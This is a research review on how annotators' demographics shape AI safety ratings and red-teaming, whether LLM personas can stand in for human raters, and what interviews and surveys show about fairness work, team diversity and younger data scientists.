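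Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed ratings from 252 of these annotators. In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white annotators. Over all the conversations, race alone made no clear difference, but race and gender together did. Homan and colleagues estimated that East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white men to call it unsafe. They contradict themselves on age, writing in the text that older annotators gave fewer "safe" ratings but in a caption that "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

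Ratings of images show a similar pattern. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 annotators in 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, ethnicity and age. The annotators rated 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt, for harm to themselves and to others. The table shows the chance that someone from the first group would give a higher rating than someone from the second, where 50% means no difference.

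| Groups compared | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 57% | 53% |
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Generation Z and Generation X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The differences were smaller when people judged harm to others, perhaps because they were then trying to imagine the same public.

Companies often collect only three to five ratings per image, so Rastogi and colleagues also simulated panels of five. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian annotators would each have flagged 24 to 28 (about one in 17) that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. The researchers had chosen images on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the difference would probably be smaller for ordinary images.

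The annotators also found harm in many biased images that people trained in safety policy had passed, which suggests that a diverse crowd can catch harm that experts miss. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic data on the policy-trained annotators, however, so they could not separate the effect of background from that of training. Aroyo and colleagues found the opposite pattern with chatbot conversations. In 30% of cases, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's majority label was "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%.

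People from the group that a text targets may be better placed to judge it. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 286 annotators, who judged whether a chatbot had broken rules against hate speech and stereotyping. Members of the targeted group said it had in 45% of cases. For other annotators, the paper gives 30% in the text and 39% in a table, but the same table gives 41% for each rule separately, so the real gap is probably 4 to 6 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant only for hate speech, where members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 50% of cases and other annotators said so in 41%. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes.

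Members of a group are sometimes more lenient than outsiders about content that concerns them, though. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than insiders to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Outsiders may have mistaken jokes within a group for attacks on it. If so, recruiting annotators from those three groups would make a filter fairer because it would remove less content.

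### Why group averages say little about one person

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how individuals would rate a text, using five datasets with 2,614 annotators in total. Adding each person's age, gender, race and education made almost no difference to its accuracy on people whose ratings were not in the training data. For people whose earlier ratings were in the training data, adding an identity number for each person improved the predictions much more than demographic facts did. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) also found that demographics did not significantly improve predictions of toxicity ratings. Its title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group's average is true of its members.

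*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in three datasets, no single demographic trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups.

These results are compatible with real differences between groups. Suppose that 50% of women and 40% of men would flag a certain reply as harmful. In a survey of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. But knowing a respondent's gender would not help predict whether that person would flag the reply. Without knowing it, the best guess is "no", which is right 55% of the time. With it, "no" is right for 60% of men and either guess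 is right for 50% of women, which is still 55% overall.

Wang and colleagues write one person's rating as

y = c + δ + ε

where c is how people in general see the text, δ is the shift associated with the person's demographic group, and ε is everything personal. If ε has a variance of σ² and varies independently from person to person, averaging n people from a group reduces that variance to σ²/n but leaves the group's shift in place. A small shift can therefore be obvious in an average of 1,000 people and useless for predicting one of them.

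Other facts about annotators may better predict their ratings. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only annotator traits that consistently predicted toxicity ratings were whether people minded seeing the post and whether they wanted it removed. But asking about either is close to asking for the toxicity rating again.

A low average can also hide large differences on a few items. Most chatbot conversations don't mention lynching, and a rater's race may make little difference to how they rate the ones that don't.

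### How a majority vote erases an objection

Companies usually combine several ratings into one label, by majority vote or by averaging. This removes careless mistakes, but it can also remove an objection that one group makes consistently.

Suppose a chatbot's reply contains an insult that every member of a small minority recognises. Anyone else has a 10% chance of flagging the reply. Five annotators rate it, and the company records it as unsafe if at least three flag it.

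| Minority members on the panel | Chance that the company records the reply as unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 100% |

A panel with one minority member will almost always have someone who notices the insult, which is all that the detection formula requires. But the company will still record the reply as safe 95% of the time. Collecting more ratings makes this worse. If 20% of annotators are from the minority, 28% of all annotators will flag the reply on average, and a larger panel is less likely to have a majority who flag it.

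By the same calculation, using the real ratings of the lynching conversation, a majority of five annotators would call it unsafe about 25% of the time if all five came from the white group and about 83% if all five came from the Black group, so the company could get either label without anyone making a mistake.

It is better to keep each group's ratings separate and look for replies that one group flags far more often than the others. Recording a reply as unsafe whenever anyone objects would not help much, because if five annotators each independently flag 10% of harmless replies by mistake, the company will reject 41% of them. Weidinger and colleagues instead had two annotators explain their ratings in writing. If the two disagreed strongly, a third annotator from the same targeted group read both explanations before giving a rating.

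### Recruiting testers by background

Red-teamers have to find faults as well as judge them. Weidinger and colleagues also compared red-teamers by background, using 225 people and 8,360 conversations. About half of the attacks against a group came from its own members, and the rest came from outsiders. The researchers found no significant difference in how often members' and outsiders' attacks succeeded.

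This is the most direct test of the idea that people find more faults affecting their own group, and it doesn't support that idea. But the researchers told each red-teamer which group to target and which rule to make the chatbot break. Buolamwini's choice to test face software on dark-skinned women suggests that the main benefit of lived experience is knowing where to look. If so, these instructions gave red-teamers outside the targeted group much of that benefit.

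In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) relied more on the testers' own experience to find bias. They recruited 20 people who had faced prejudice in South Korea for attending universities outside Seoul. The participants drew on the discrimination they had experienced to devise ways of exposing bias in language models. They reported stress and more negative thoughts about their own group, but also a greater sense of agency. All 20 were targets of the stereotype, so the study can't show whether graduates of prestigious universities would have found fewer faults.

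Public exercises recruit more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a NIST test of three language models that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. Singapore ran another exercise, which looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Background clearly matters when testing in different languages, since a tester who doesn't speak Thai can't judge an insult in Thai. For other traits, the effect of background is hard to separate from that of motivation, because people who expect to find bias against their own group may be more likely to volunteer.

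Ordinary users can also learn to look for bias. In *WeAudit* (2025), people used a tool to compare AI-generated images and report harms. One participant, who had thought mainly of gender bias before the exercise, noticed bias against people from outside the United States, like themselves. About half of those who answered a follow-up survey said they had since looked for bias in AI systems they used in daily life.

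But a crowd can overlook bias that matches its own stereotypes. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model play people of different races, genders and political views, and collected 506 everyday situations in which its choices differed by group. They then showed 500 Americans pairs of cases drawn from 306 of these situations and asked which case in each pair more urgently needed review. When several people saw the same pair, two of them agreed only 52.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

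In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to sound an alarm when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this portrayed women as fearful, while another thought it realistic. Cases about gender identity, including one in which every non-binary character made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one, received the lowest priority overall. Alexander and colleagues did not recruit participants by background, so it is unclear whether non-binary people would have ranked these cases higher. If they would have, the pooled ranking hid their view, just as a majority vote does.

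### Language models as stand-ins

Recruiting people from many groups takes time and money, so some researchers have tried asking a language model to answer as a member of each group would.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 models on texts that human annotators had already rated for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. When given no demographic profile to answer as, the models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, all matched white annotators' ratings better than those of Black or Asian annotators. Adding a profile worsened the match for several groups. For example, telling these models to answer as a Black woman reduced their match with Black women's offensiveness ratings by 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1.

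The next table shows why. It compares each group's real offensiveness ratings with the average of all annotators, then shows how the models' ratings changed when the models received that group's profile. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
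| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated the real difference for Black annotators by about half and showed one for women where none existed. Larger models matched people better overall, but the profiles helped them no more than they helped smaller models. Profiles did improve the match for every group in models without instruction training, so this training may be part of the cause.

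Other tests were a little more encouraging. When Rastogi and colleagues gave a small Google model each group's demographics, the correlation between its ratings and the group's rose from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak. Wang and colleagues prompted models to reason about how a person's background might affect their reading of a text. The correlation between the models' ratings and the average of all annotators rose from 0.43 to 0.54, but the correlation with each group's average rose only from 0.27 to 0.30. Predictions for individuals hardly changed. Simulated annotators may therefore help a company estimate the overall average, but not the views of a particular minority to the same extent.

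These three studies did not include the largest commercial models, which may do better. But Alexander and colleagues found a related problem in GPT-5.4, a more capable OpenAI model. They gave it 20 characters per group, each with a different name, personality and history. In 48.6% of the situations, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice. The researchers had searched for situations that divided the groups, which raised this figure. Even so, real groups are seldom unanimous. For example, nearly a third of the Black annotators did not call the lynching conversation unsafe.

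*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) warns against replacing people with such profiles, which often fail for the groups they are meant to represent. It proposes using ratings from real people to correct the model's ratings.

Invented characters may be safer as a source of ideas for red-teaming than as a source of simulated ratings. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a tool that uses them to help people, including policy analysts and product managers who don't know the technical methods, write attacks. A company can test a suggested attack on the chatbot, but it can't check a simulated rating without asking real people. It still needs people to decide whether the chatbot's reply is harmful.

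### From annotators to data scientists

Data scientists may not label comments themselves, but they often choose the annotators, write the instructions and decide how to combine the ratings. These studies give them good reason to recruit several annotators from the group the content is about, and to look at those annotators' ratings separately before combining them with the rest.

The studies don't support treating a colleague as a spokesperson for a group. Even in the comparison where Rastogi and colleagues found the largest gap, the white annotator would give the higher harm rating about 43% of the time. Two Black data scientists can offer informed opinions, but a company that wants to know how Black users in general see a reply has to ask many more people. Rastogi and colleagues paid each annotator $22.50, or about $14,300 for all 637, much less than a data scientist's salary.

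Someone at the company must still think of commissioning such a study and take its results seriously. A diverse team might be more likely to do so, but none of these studies tested that.

Differences in how people judge harm also don't show that they would build different models. Whether a joke is offensive depends partly on who hears it, but whether a program underestimates women's maths scores doesn't depend on who is judging. Cowgill and colleagues studied programs that estimate maths scores and found no sign that women or members of minorities wrote less biased ones.

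## What interviews and surveys show about fairness work

Researchers have mostly asked the people who build AI systems what happens inside a company after someone suspects that a system is unfair, which studies of annotators and error rates can't show. Researchers can use these interviews to follow a concern from when someone notices a fault through to whether anyone fixes it.

### Noticing a problem

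In June and early July 2024, De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes interviewed 25 people, three of them in writing, at a software company in Brazil and Portugal for *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026). The interviews covered four AI projects: a sign-language translator, models of industrial processes for an oil and gas company, an educational use of language models, and a face-recognition system for a cosmetics company. Ten of the participants were data scientists, and the rest were mainly designers, testers and programmers. Of the 25, 16 were men and 20 were white.

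Participants said that diversity helps deal with bias in six ways: it brings in different perspectives, builds empathy with users, exposes discrimination, makes decisions fairer, supplies expertise for complicated cases and guards against untested assumptions. These roles overlap, and the specific cases participants described are more informative than the list.

One participant said that a deaf colleague had made the team rethink how people would interact with the system, and that accessibility went from a side issue to a reason to question the basic design. Another said that having a deaf person on the project "completely changed the way we worked". A third described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches on the skin, because standard models had failed to represent them.

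The deaf colleague is a good example of lived experience changing a design. It seems likely that this person worked on the sign-language translator. If so, the benefit may have come partly from knowing the language, since engineers who don't sign can't judge a translation. The case is therefore better evidence for hiring people who know the product's users at first hand than for demographic variety in general.

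Many of the other comments were about hypothetical teams. One participant said that an all-white team might have nobody sensitive enough to notice racial bias. This is a plausible prediction rather than an account of a colleague catching a bias.

A second paper by de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, lists six signs that practitioners take as warnings of bias. Four are technical: training data that leave out real-world conditions, unbalanced data, badly chosen measures of success, and unsystematic testing. The other two are developers who overlook how varied their users are, and a team whose members are too alike.

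One participant explained that a team may train a system only on pictures of people against a plain background that contrasts with their skin and clothes. This makes the task easier, but the system may fail in a crowded shopping centre. The same participant warned that a model can reach 90% accuracy while misclassifying an entire category, by giving the same answer every time when that answer is right for 900 cases out of 1,000. People of any background can learn to check for faults like these.

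The evidence that a uniform team is a warning sign is mostly participants' opinions. It also doesn't independently confirm the findings on diversity, because the two papers appear to use the same interviews. They describe the same company, the same five weeks and the same mix of participants, and some of the quotations are nearly identical. For the second paper, the researchers also followed two of the company's Slack discussion groups, but the exchange they quote is about efficiency, accuracy and carbon emissions. The researchers did not compare the finished systems of teams with and without the warning signs.

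Some of the most serious faults arise before there is a model to test. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in late 2023, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Each described a past project, then worked through a hypothetical one in which they chose what a model should predict about patients or students. Most made do with data collected for another purpose and adjusted the target variable until the result seemed good enough.

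One data scientist wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new university students. The model predicted students' grades from their standardised test scores, and the data scientist treated grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. Some evidence supported this, since students with lower grades than predicted were more willing to copy homework. But a student who works nights or looks after a parent may also get lower grades than predicted. The measure would count this as a lack of effort, and checking how well the model predicts grades wouldn't reveal the mistake.

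Specialist knowledge helped several participants find faults in their target variables. One showed essays to former teachers on the staff and asked why each had received its score. Another went through 20 to 30 rounds of revision with a vet to define a disease in animals. A third was building a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease, and realised that only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results. The model might have failed on everyone else, so the team abandoned it. These participants needed an understanding of teaching, medicine or how the data came about, which is a matter of informational diversity.

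*Who Cares About Fairness* (Biedma Nunez, 2022), a bachelor's thesis, gives a weaker hint of the same thing. Biedma Nunez asked 30 practitioners and students to explore medical datasets containing known and planted faults. A participant trained in industrial design wanted to talk to people who used similar systems before looking at the data. Another pointed out that software for measuring fairness helps people who already suspect a harm but doesn't reveal harms they haven't thought of.

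### Raising it, and who pays for doing so

People are unlikely to raise a fairness concern if they don't recognise it as one. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. They recruited people through LinkedIn and personal contacts without mentioning fairness, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it.

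Some participants confused fairness with accuracy. One said that a model built on a Covid-19 dataset was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Someone who believes this has no reason to object to a model that works well overall but badly for a small group.

Those who do see a problem may have nowhere to record it. Ten of the 26 participants reported that their organisation kept no official documentation of fairness requirements, and one said that everything went through internal meetings. A concern raised only in a meeting can be lost when the people who attended change jobs.

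Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found that these workers took on great personal risk when they raised problems, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Frequent team reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on.

The risk falls on individuals partly because the drawbacks and benefits of a repair affect different people. If a repair delays a launch by a month, the product team misses its target, and everyone on the team knows who asked for the delay. The repair benefits job applicants or patients outside the company, most of whom will never know there was a fault. When the person who objects belongs to the group the system harms, colleagues may also dismiss the objection as a personal grievance.

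This is a problem for the argument from lived experience, because the people it relies on to notice faults may face the worst consequences for mentioning them. An observant new employee who stays quiet may report fewer faults than a less observant senior colleague who feels secure. Hiring the new employee is still worthwhile, but the company loses much of the benefit unless it makes speaking up safer.

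Interviews are a poor way to measure these costs. Nobody interviewed at the Brazilian company reported conflict or tension related to diversity, although other researchers have found both in software teams. De Souza Santos and colleagues suggest that the teams may have worked well together, but they acknowledge that the interviewers knew who the participants were and that participants may have given socially acceptable answers. An employee who had suffered for raising a concern would have had good reason not to mention it in an interview the employer had approved.

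### Getting it accepted

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, most of whom worked on projects where a fairness concern would probably have stalled at this step. When asked how they weighed fairness against performance, usability and deadlines, 16 described leaving fairness out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable, and four treated it as a core value for which they might extend a deadline. When fairness competed with new features, 16 put the features first, and five ranked fairness higher or gave the two equal weight.

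Knowing about fairness did not guarantee that it would get priority. One data science manager, who used several formal measures of fairness and broke results down by gender, age and region, said that fairness would lose out unless somebody had explicitly made it a product requirement. Another participant would deliver a system on time with fairness problems unfixed and tell the supervisor or customer which ones remained.

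The sample was small and not random, so 16 out of 26 is not an estimate for the whole industry. But earlier researchers found similar pressures. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people in industry for a 2021 study of responsible AI, and found that company culture, organisational support and how resources were allocated could help or hinder the work. In a 2022 study, Madaio and colleagues interviewed and held workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, who were planning tests of how well their systems worked for different groups. Business pressures led the practitioners to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. The newer interviews suggest that this conflict persists after several more years of public debate about AI ethics, although the samples differ too much to show a trend.

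Open opposition may be less common than a lack of clear rules. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (Malik, Bano and Zowghi, 2025) reports a survey of 61 practitioners, conducted for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between October and December 2024. Asked about the challenges of governing diversity and inclusion in AI, 54% named a lack of clear guidelines and 13% named resistance from stakeholders. Without clear rules, anyone who raises a concern has to persuade each manager from scratch.

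Managers may also distrust the evidence. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had built a model that combined several signs of students' engagement with a learning product. Software engineers and product managers doubted the model when it contradicted their belief that a new feature had worked. The data scientist thought the complex model had advantages, but went back to a single outcome that colleagues regarded as "hard data". Someone who argues that a hiring model should predict something other than managers' ratings could face the same reaction, since those ratings also look like hard data.

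### Fixing it

Even when everyone agrees there is a problem, the people building a system may lack the data to measure it. Holstein and colleagues described this in 2019, after interviewing 35 practitioners and surveying 267. According to Boufaied and colleagues' summary of that study, researchers were concentrating on correcting algorithms, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting data and checking systems when demographic information was limited.

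Five years later, 49% of the practitioners in the CSIRO survey named the lack of complete and accurate demographic data as a challenge. Malik and colleagues point out that anonymising data can also hide the details people need to find a bias, and 62% said their organisation did this.

Asking people to volunteer demographic details helps only if enough of them do. Suppose a firm's hiring model selects 50% of qualified applicants from one group and 30% from another, but only 40 qualified people in each group have disclosed which group they belong to. The margin of error on the 20-point gap would be about 21 points, so the firm could not rule out chance.

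A few of the practitioners interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues had trouble with two newer problems, unfair behaviour in language models and AI-generated images in their data. Rebalancing the training data is one of the most common ways to fix unfairness, but a team that builds a product on another company's language model usually can't do this.

The measures that companies use to judge a product can also make unfairness harder to fix. Only three of the 26 participants reported using explicit measures of fairness. Eleven relied on general performance measures such as accuracy, and 12 did little or no evaluation of fairness. Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists were often flexible about whether a target variable measured the right thing, but several had strict minimums for predictive performance.

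One of these minimums was a score of 0.7 on a common measure called AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the outcome above a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A team with this minimum, and none for fairness, could reject a fairer target because it lowered the AUC from 0.71 to 0.69.

An AI engineer in Ecuador told Boufaied and colleagues about a model that kept making mistakes on Black people there. The team had used an American dataset, so the company had its own staff collect and label more data. When asked about priorities, though, the engineer said they did not measure fairness and cared mainly about performance. The new data may well have helped, but the company would need to compare error rates by group to know.

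Finally, somebody has to be responsible for the repair. Nine of the 26 participants said that technical staff or subject experts interpreted what fairness required, seven said that teams drawn from several departments did, and only four mentioned managers or other leaders. Technical staff can identify a fault, but often can't postpone a release. Responsibility also declines once a system is in use. In the CSIRO survey, 59% said that their organisation considered diversity and inclusion while planning and developing AI systems, and 41% said that it did so afterwards. When the builders have moved on to another project, there may be nobody responsible for fixing a fault that appears after release.

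### What practitioners believe about diverse teams

When asked directly, most respondents to the CSIRO survey said they thought diverse teams reduce bias. The table shows this belief alongside what they said about their organisations.

| Answer | Share of the 61 respondents |
|---|---|
| Diverse and inclusive data reduce bias in AI | 87% |
| Diverse and inclusive teams reduce bias in AI | 67% |
| Diverse teams have little or no real effect | 10% |
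| The organisation audits its datasets for bias | 41% |
| The organisation regularly audits how inclusive its AI systems are | 21% |
| The organisation has fully implemented policies on diversity and inclusion in AI | 18% |

More respondents had faith in diverse data than in diverse teams, by 20 percentage points. This ranking matches the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, in which better training data reduced bias and the engineers' gender made no detectable difference. Yet fewer than half of the respondents said their organisation audited its data.

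In Malik and colleagues' survey, six of the 61 respondents (10%) had doubts about diverse teams, too few to show what kind of person is sceptical. The researchers describe these doubts as common among men, who made up 67% of the doubters. But men also made up 67% of all respondents, so they were no more likely than anyone else to be doubters.

The survey also can't show how many practitioners believe that diverse teams reduce bias. The researchers recruited through professional networks, mailing lists and social media, and people with strong views on diversity were probably more likely to respond. Suppose that half of 1,000 practitioners hold this belief, and that 10% of them answer the survey but only 5% of the others do. The researchers would receive 75 responses, 50 of them from believers, and would report that 67% agreed. The sample was also unusual in that 70% of respondents identified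 as Asian and very few as Black or Indigenous.

### Why practitioners' accounts and experiments disagree

The interviews at the Brazilian company give a much more favourable picture of diversity than the experiments do, partly because they record what people think happened. Team members remember the colleague who spotted a fault, but they don't know which faults everyone missed or how a different team would have handled the same project.

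Some of the enthusiasm for team diversity also seems to depend on being asked about it. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that they invited people to reflect on how diversity influences the discovery and correction of bias, which most people in the field regard as good things. When Boufaied and colleagues instead asked their 26 participants which techniques they used to promote fairness, participants mentioned data, models and ethical discussion, or said they used none. Team diversity was not among the themes, although people may not think of their colleagues as a technique.

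Interviewers can change people's answers without intending to. In Biedma Nunez's thesis, participants who were new to demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups, all thought at first it was a good indicator of fairness. After the interviewer explained its limitations, they all said people should not use it to assess fairness. They may have learned from the explanation, or they may equally have followed the interviewer's lead.

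Above all, none of these researchers tested the finished systems. De Souza Santos and colleagues did not publish error rates for the sign-language translator before and after the deaf colleague's contribution, or compare it with a similar product built by hearing engineers. Participants may be right that diversity made their systems fairer, but their confidence does not show how much fairer.

Defenders of the interviews can reply that the experiments tested the wrong thing. The deaf colleague helped by making other people question the design, and an experiment in which engineers worked alone, like the one by Cowgill and colleagues, could not have detected that.

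This is a good reason not to treat the experiments as proof that diversity doesn't matter, but it isn't evidence that conversations in diverse teams reduce bias. The student pairs in the loan experiment by Magalhães and colleagues did talk to each other, and the differences between diverse and non-diverse pairs were small and mixed. However, their discussions lasted about an hour, which gave them little time to build the trust a colleague might need before challenging a design.

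Researchers could learn more by tracking concerns as they arise. A company could record every fairness concern, who raised it and what happened next, and have outsiders measure the system's errors for each group before and after any change. If employees from underrepresented groups raised concerns that others had missed, and the resulting changes reduced those errors, this would supply the evidence the interviews now lack. If managers rejected such concerns, the company would know that hiring more people from those groups was not enough.

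## Whether younger data scientists make a difference

Managers can most easily overlook their newest staff's concerns, yet Wang and others hope that young recruits will make AI fairer. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what "younger" means. A 23-year-old in a first job is young, belongs to a recent generation, and is new to the work, and each of these could affect how they build a model.

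### Birth cohort, age and career stage

A birth cohort, such as Generation Z, is everyone born in a given span of years. People stay in the same cohort for life, while their age changes every year. Career stage depends on how long someone has worked in the field, so a 45-year-old who retrained last year is at an early stage.

Employers have reason to care why younger data scientists might reduce bias. If Gen Z cares about fairness because of when they grew up, a company that hires them will keep the benefit as they move into senior jobs. If people care more when they are young, the benefit will fade as they age. If the cause is recent training, a 45-year-old who has just changed careers may help as much as a new graduate.

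One survey can't separate age from cohort. Suppose that in 2026, 60% of data scientists aged 25 and 50% of those aged 45 say they would delay a release to fix an unfair model. The gap could come from their ages or from their birth years. Repeating the survey later helps less than one might expect, because opinion across the whole profession may also have moved. Write a for age, b for birth year and p for the year of the survey, and suppose each has a steady effect on concern:

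concern = αa + βb + γp

Age plus birth year equals the survey year, give or take a year, so a + b − p = 0. An analyst can therefore add any number to α and β, subtract it from γ, and get exactly the same predictions. The analyst can't tell from the data alone which version is right, and has to add an assumption, for example that opinion in the profession as a whole did not change.

We lack direct evidence on whether a data scientist's age affects the fairness of the AI systems they build. A direct test would have people of different ages build a model for the same task, then compare the models' errors for each demographic group. Cowgill and colleagues used a suitable task, but they did not report results by age, and most of their engineers had little work experience. Any conclusion about the effect of age is therefore a guess based on indirect evidence about values, skill and power.

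### What younger practitioners say they care about

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, 14% of them data scientists, through a website that pays people to take part in research. Gen Z made up 27% of the sample and millennials 40%. Overall, 57% said that their employer's software raised ethical issues. The issues could be of any kind, and respondents mentioned privacy most often in their comments.

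The answers differed significantly by gender, nationality, country of residence, social class and years of experience. Olson and colleagues do not list generation among these differences. But they had only about 59 Gen Z respondents to compare with about 128 older ones, so they could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 22 percentage points. The survey does not support the idea that Gen Z sees more problems, though it could have missed a moderate difference.

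The result for experience is also hard to use. The test shows only that at least one experience group differed from another, not whether concern rises or falls with experience. The sample was also unusual, in that its two largest groups were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones. Experience overlapped with other traits in this sample, so an apparent effect of experience could be due to where people work.

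Malik and colleagues describe early to mid-career practitioners as the strongest advocates for fairness. This group made up 70% of the respondents who said that diversity and inclusion make AI fairer. But 79% of all respondents had worked in the field for ten years or less. If "mid-career" means up to ten years, less experienced practitioners were no more likely than their seniors to give that answer.

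Polls of a whole generation may also be a poor guide to the views of the few who become data scientists. Olson and colleagues cite 2022 research by Jakesch and others in which AI practitioners valued responsible AI less than the general public did. If young practitioners differ from other young people in the same way, the polls that Wang quoted overstate how much Gen Z data scientists care.

Generations don't seem to differ much in the harms they recognise. Rastogi and colleagues found that their Gen Z and Gen X annotators gave almost identical ratings on average.

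Even sincere concern may not affect what people do at work. In the survey by Olson and colleagues, 38% of respondents said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The researchers did not ask how many refused. Someone who objected but still wrote the code would count in such a survey as having strong ethical concerns, though the objection would not have helped the people who use the software.

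### Whether recent training helps

Young data scientists might be better at reducing bias if they learned about fairness at university, which many of their older colleagues had no chance to do. But few of the students in Anaconda's 2020 survey were learning AI ethics, and a course can cover ethics without teaching anyone how to fix a biased model.

Olson and colleagues cite a 2018 study by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, which found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had limited influence on software developers' decisions. A course that mostly teaches students what such a code contains may have just as little effect.

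Researchers who evaluate teaching also have to decide what counts as success. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) presents a questionnaire they could use. Some items measure whether people feel confident in their ability to uphold ethical conduct and voice their views effectively. Others cover whether they expect computing institutions to deal properly with reported concerns. It is useful to separate the two because a graduate may feel able to raise a problem but expect nobody to act on it.

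But confidence is a poor measure of skill. Cowgill and colleagues gave engineers technical guidance that most of them did not follow, yet a student who had just read the same guidance might well have reported feeling more confident.

A more convincing evaluation would randomly assign students to a fairness course or another course, then give all of them a dataset with a hidden flaw and see who repairs it. If 40% of students would repair the flaw without the fairness course and 55% with it, researchers would need about 170 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To learn whether the skill lasts, they would have to retest the same people after a year or two at work. If half the students had dropped out of the study by then, each group would need to start with about 340.

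People also learn on the job. Olson and colleagues cite research on "privacy champions", employees who promote privacy within software teams. These employees thought code reviews and practical training had more effect on privacy than the training given to new staff. If the same is true of fairness, a few years of reviewing other people's models may do more to reduce bias than a recent degree.

Some of the knowledge needed to spot a bad target variable takes even longer to gain. The data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed found faults with help from former teachers and a vet. A new graduate could ask the same people for help, but would first have to suspect that something is wrong.

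In the study by Verheyden and colleagues, the people who found the planted biases tended to be younger. This is the best evidence in favour of younger data scientists, but these people were not technical experts and did not build anything, so it is not enough to conclude that younger data scientists build fairer models.

### Seeing a problem without the power to stop it

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2023) examined software engineers' ethical concerns and what they felt they could do about them. According to Olson and colleagues' summary, acting on a concern depended heavily on convincing decision-makers to spend resources on it. Money worries made some engineers less willing to get involved. When their concerns were dismissed, some engineers presented them again as risks to the company's finances or reputation, and others put less effort into their work.

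These obstacles aren't unique to junior staff, but they probably affect them more. A recruit on probation has less influence over budgets and a weaker position if a manager takes offence. A simple model shows why caring more may not be enough. Suppose that people speak up when

p × b > c

where p is the chance that speaking up changes the product, b is how much they value the change, and c is the personal cost they expect. A senior engineer with p = 0.5, b = 10 and c = 2 will speak up, because 5 is more than 2. A recruit who cares twice as much, with b = 20, but has p = 0.1 and c = 4 will stay silent, because 2 is less than 4. The recruit would speak up if the chance of success rose above 0.2, or if the cost fell below 2. The numbers are invented, and people don't calculate like this, but the example shows how a company could hire more idealistic staff and hear fewer objections.

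Olson and colleagues found that, of the people who had reported ethical issues, only 61% felt their employer valued their opinions on these issues, and 25% said they could rarely or never intervene. Of those who answered a question about sharing their views with senior colleagues, 27% said doing so rarely or never influenced the product. Answers to this question differed by years of experience, but again the test doesn't show that influence grows steadily with experience.

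People who shared their concerns more often also reported more influence, with a correlation of 0.59. Olson and colleagues suggest that people whose concerns are ignored may stop raising them. If so, how a manager treats a recruit's first objection could affect whether the recruit speaks up for years afterwards. But the correlation would also appear if people with influence had more reason to speak.

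Influence depends on more than seniority. Respondents in Africa and other poorer regions were more likely to say that they could intervene and that their views affected the product. The sample included 72 South Africans, and Olson and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it, that South African companies place more emphasis on consulting employees. If they're right, a junior data scientist in one company may have more say than a senior one in another.

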